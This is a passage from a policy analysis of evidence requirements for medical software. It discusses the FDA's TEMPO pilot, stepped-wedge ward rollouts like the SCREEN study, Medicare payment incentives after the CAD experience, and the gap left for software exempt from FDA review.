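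The FDA's TEMPO pilot, which includes Limbic's therapy phone calls, already gives companies early access in exchange for data. What the FDA can learn depends on whether the companies also follow similar patients who do not use the product, as the researchers did in reSET's trial. Early access does not help companies whose detection software is already cleared, so the pilot does not fill the gap that CAD exposed.

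Hospitals could produce better evidence by randomizing the order in which wards start using a program, as SCREEN did. Most hospitals already introduce software gradually, so randomizing the order adds little delay, and every ward eventually gets the program. This design works best for outcomes that appear quickly.

Insurers may have more influence than the FDA here. Medicare's payment did far more than FDA approval to spread CAD, since use stayed below 5% until the payment rose. Abulibdeh and colleagues want Medicare and other insurers to tie payment to proven benefit. The FDA could then keep authorizing accurate software, while insurers withheld extra payment until someone had shown that it helped. This plan would not work for software that hospitals buy out of their general budgets, including many sepsis alerts, because no insurer pays for it separately.

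None of these proposals would affect excluded decision support or risk scores under enforcement discretion. The makers of these products do not have to send the FDA evidence of accuracy or benefit. If the FDA required outcome trials only for the devices it actively regulates, a company with a borderline product would have one more reason to redesign it to avoid review. Hospitals and insurers can ask for evidence regardless of a product's legal status, and they are the only ones likely to ask for it when the software is excluded.
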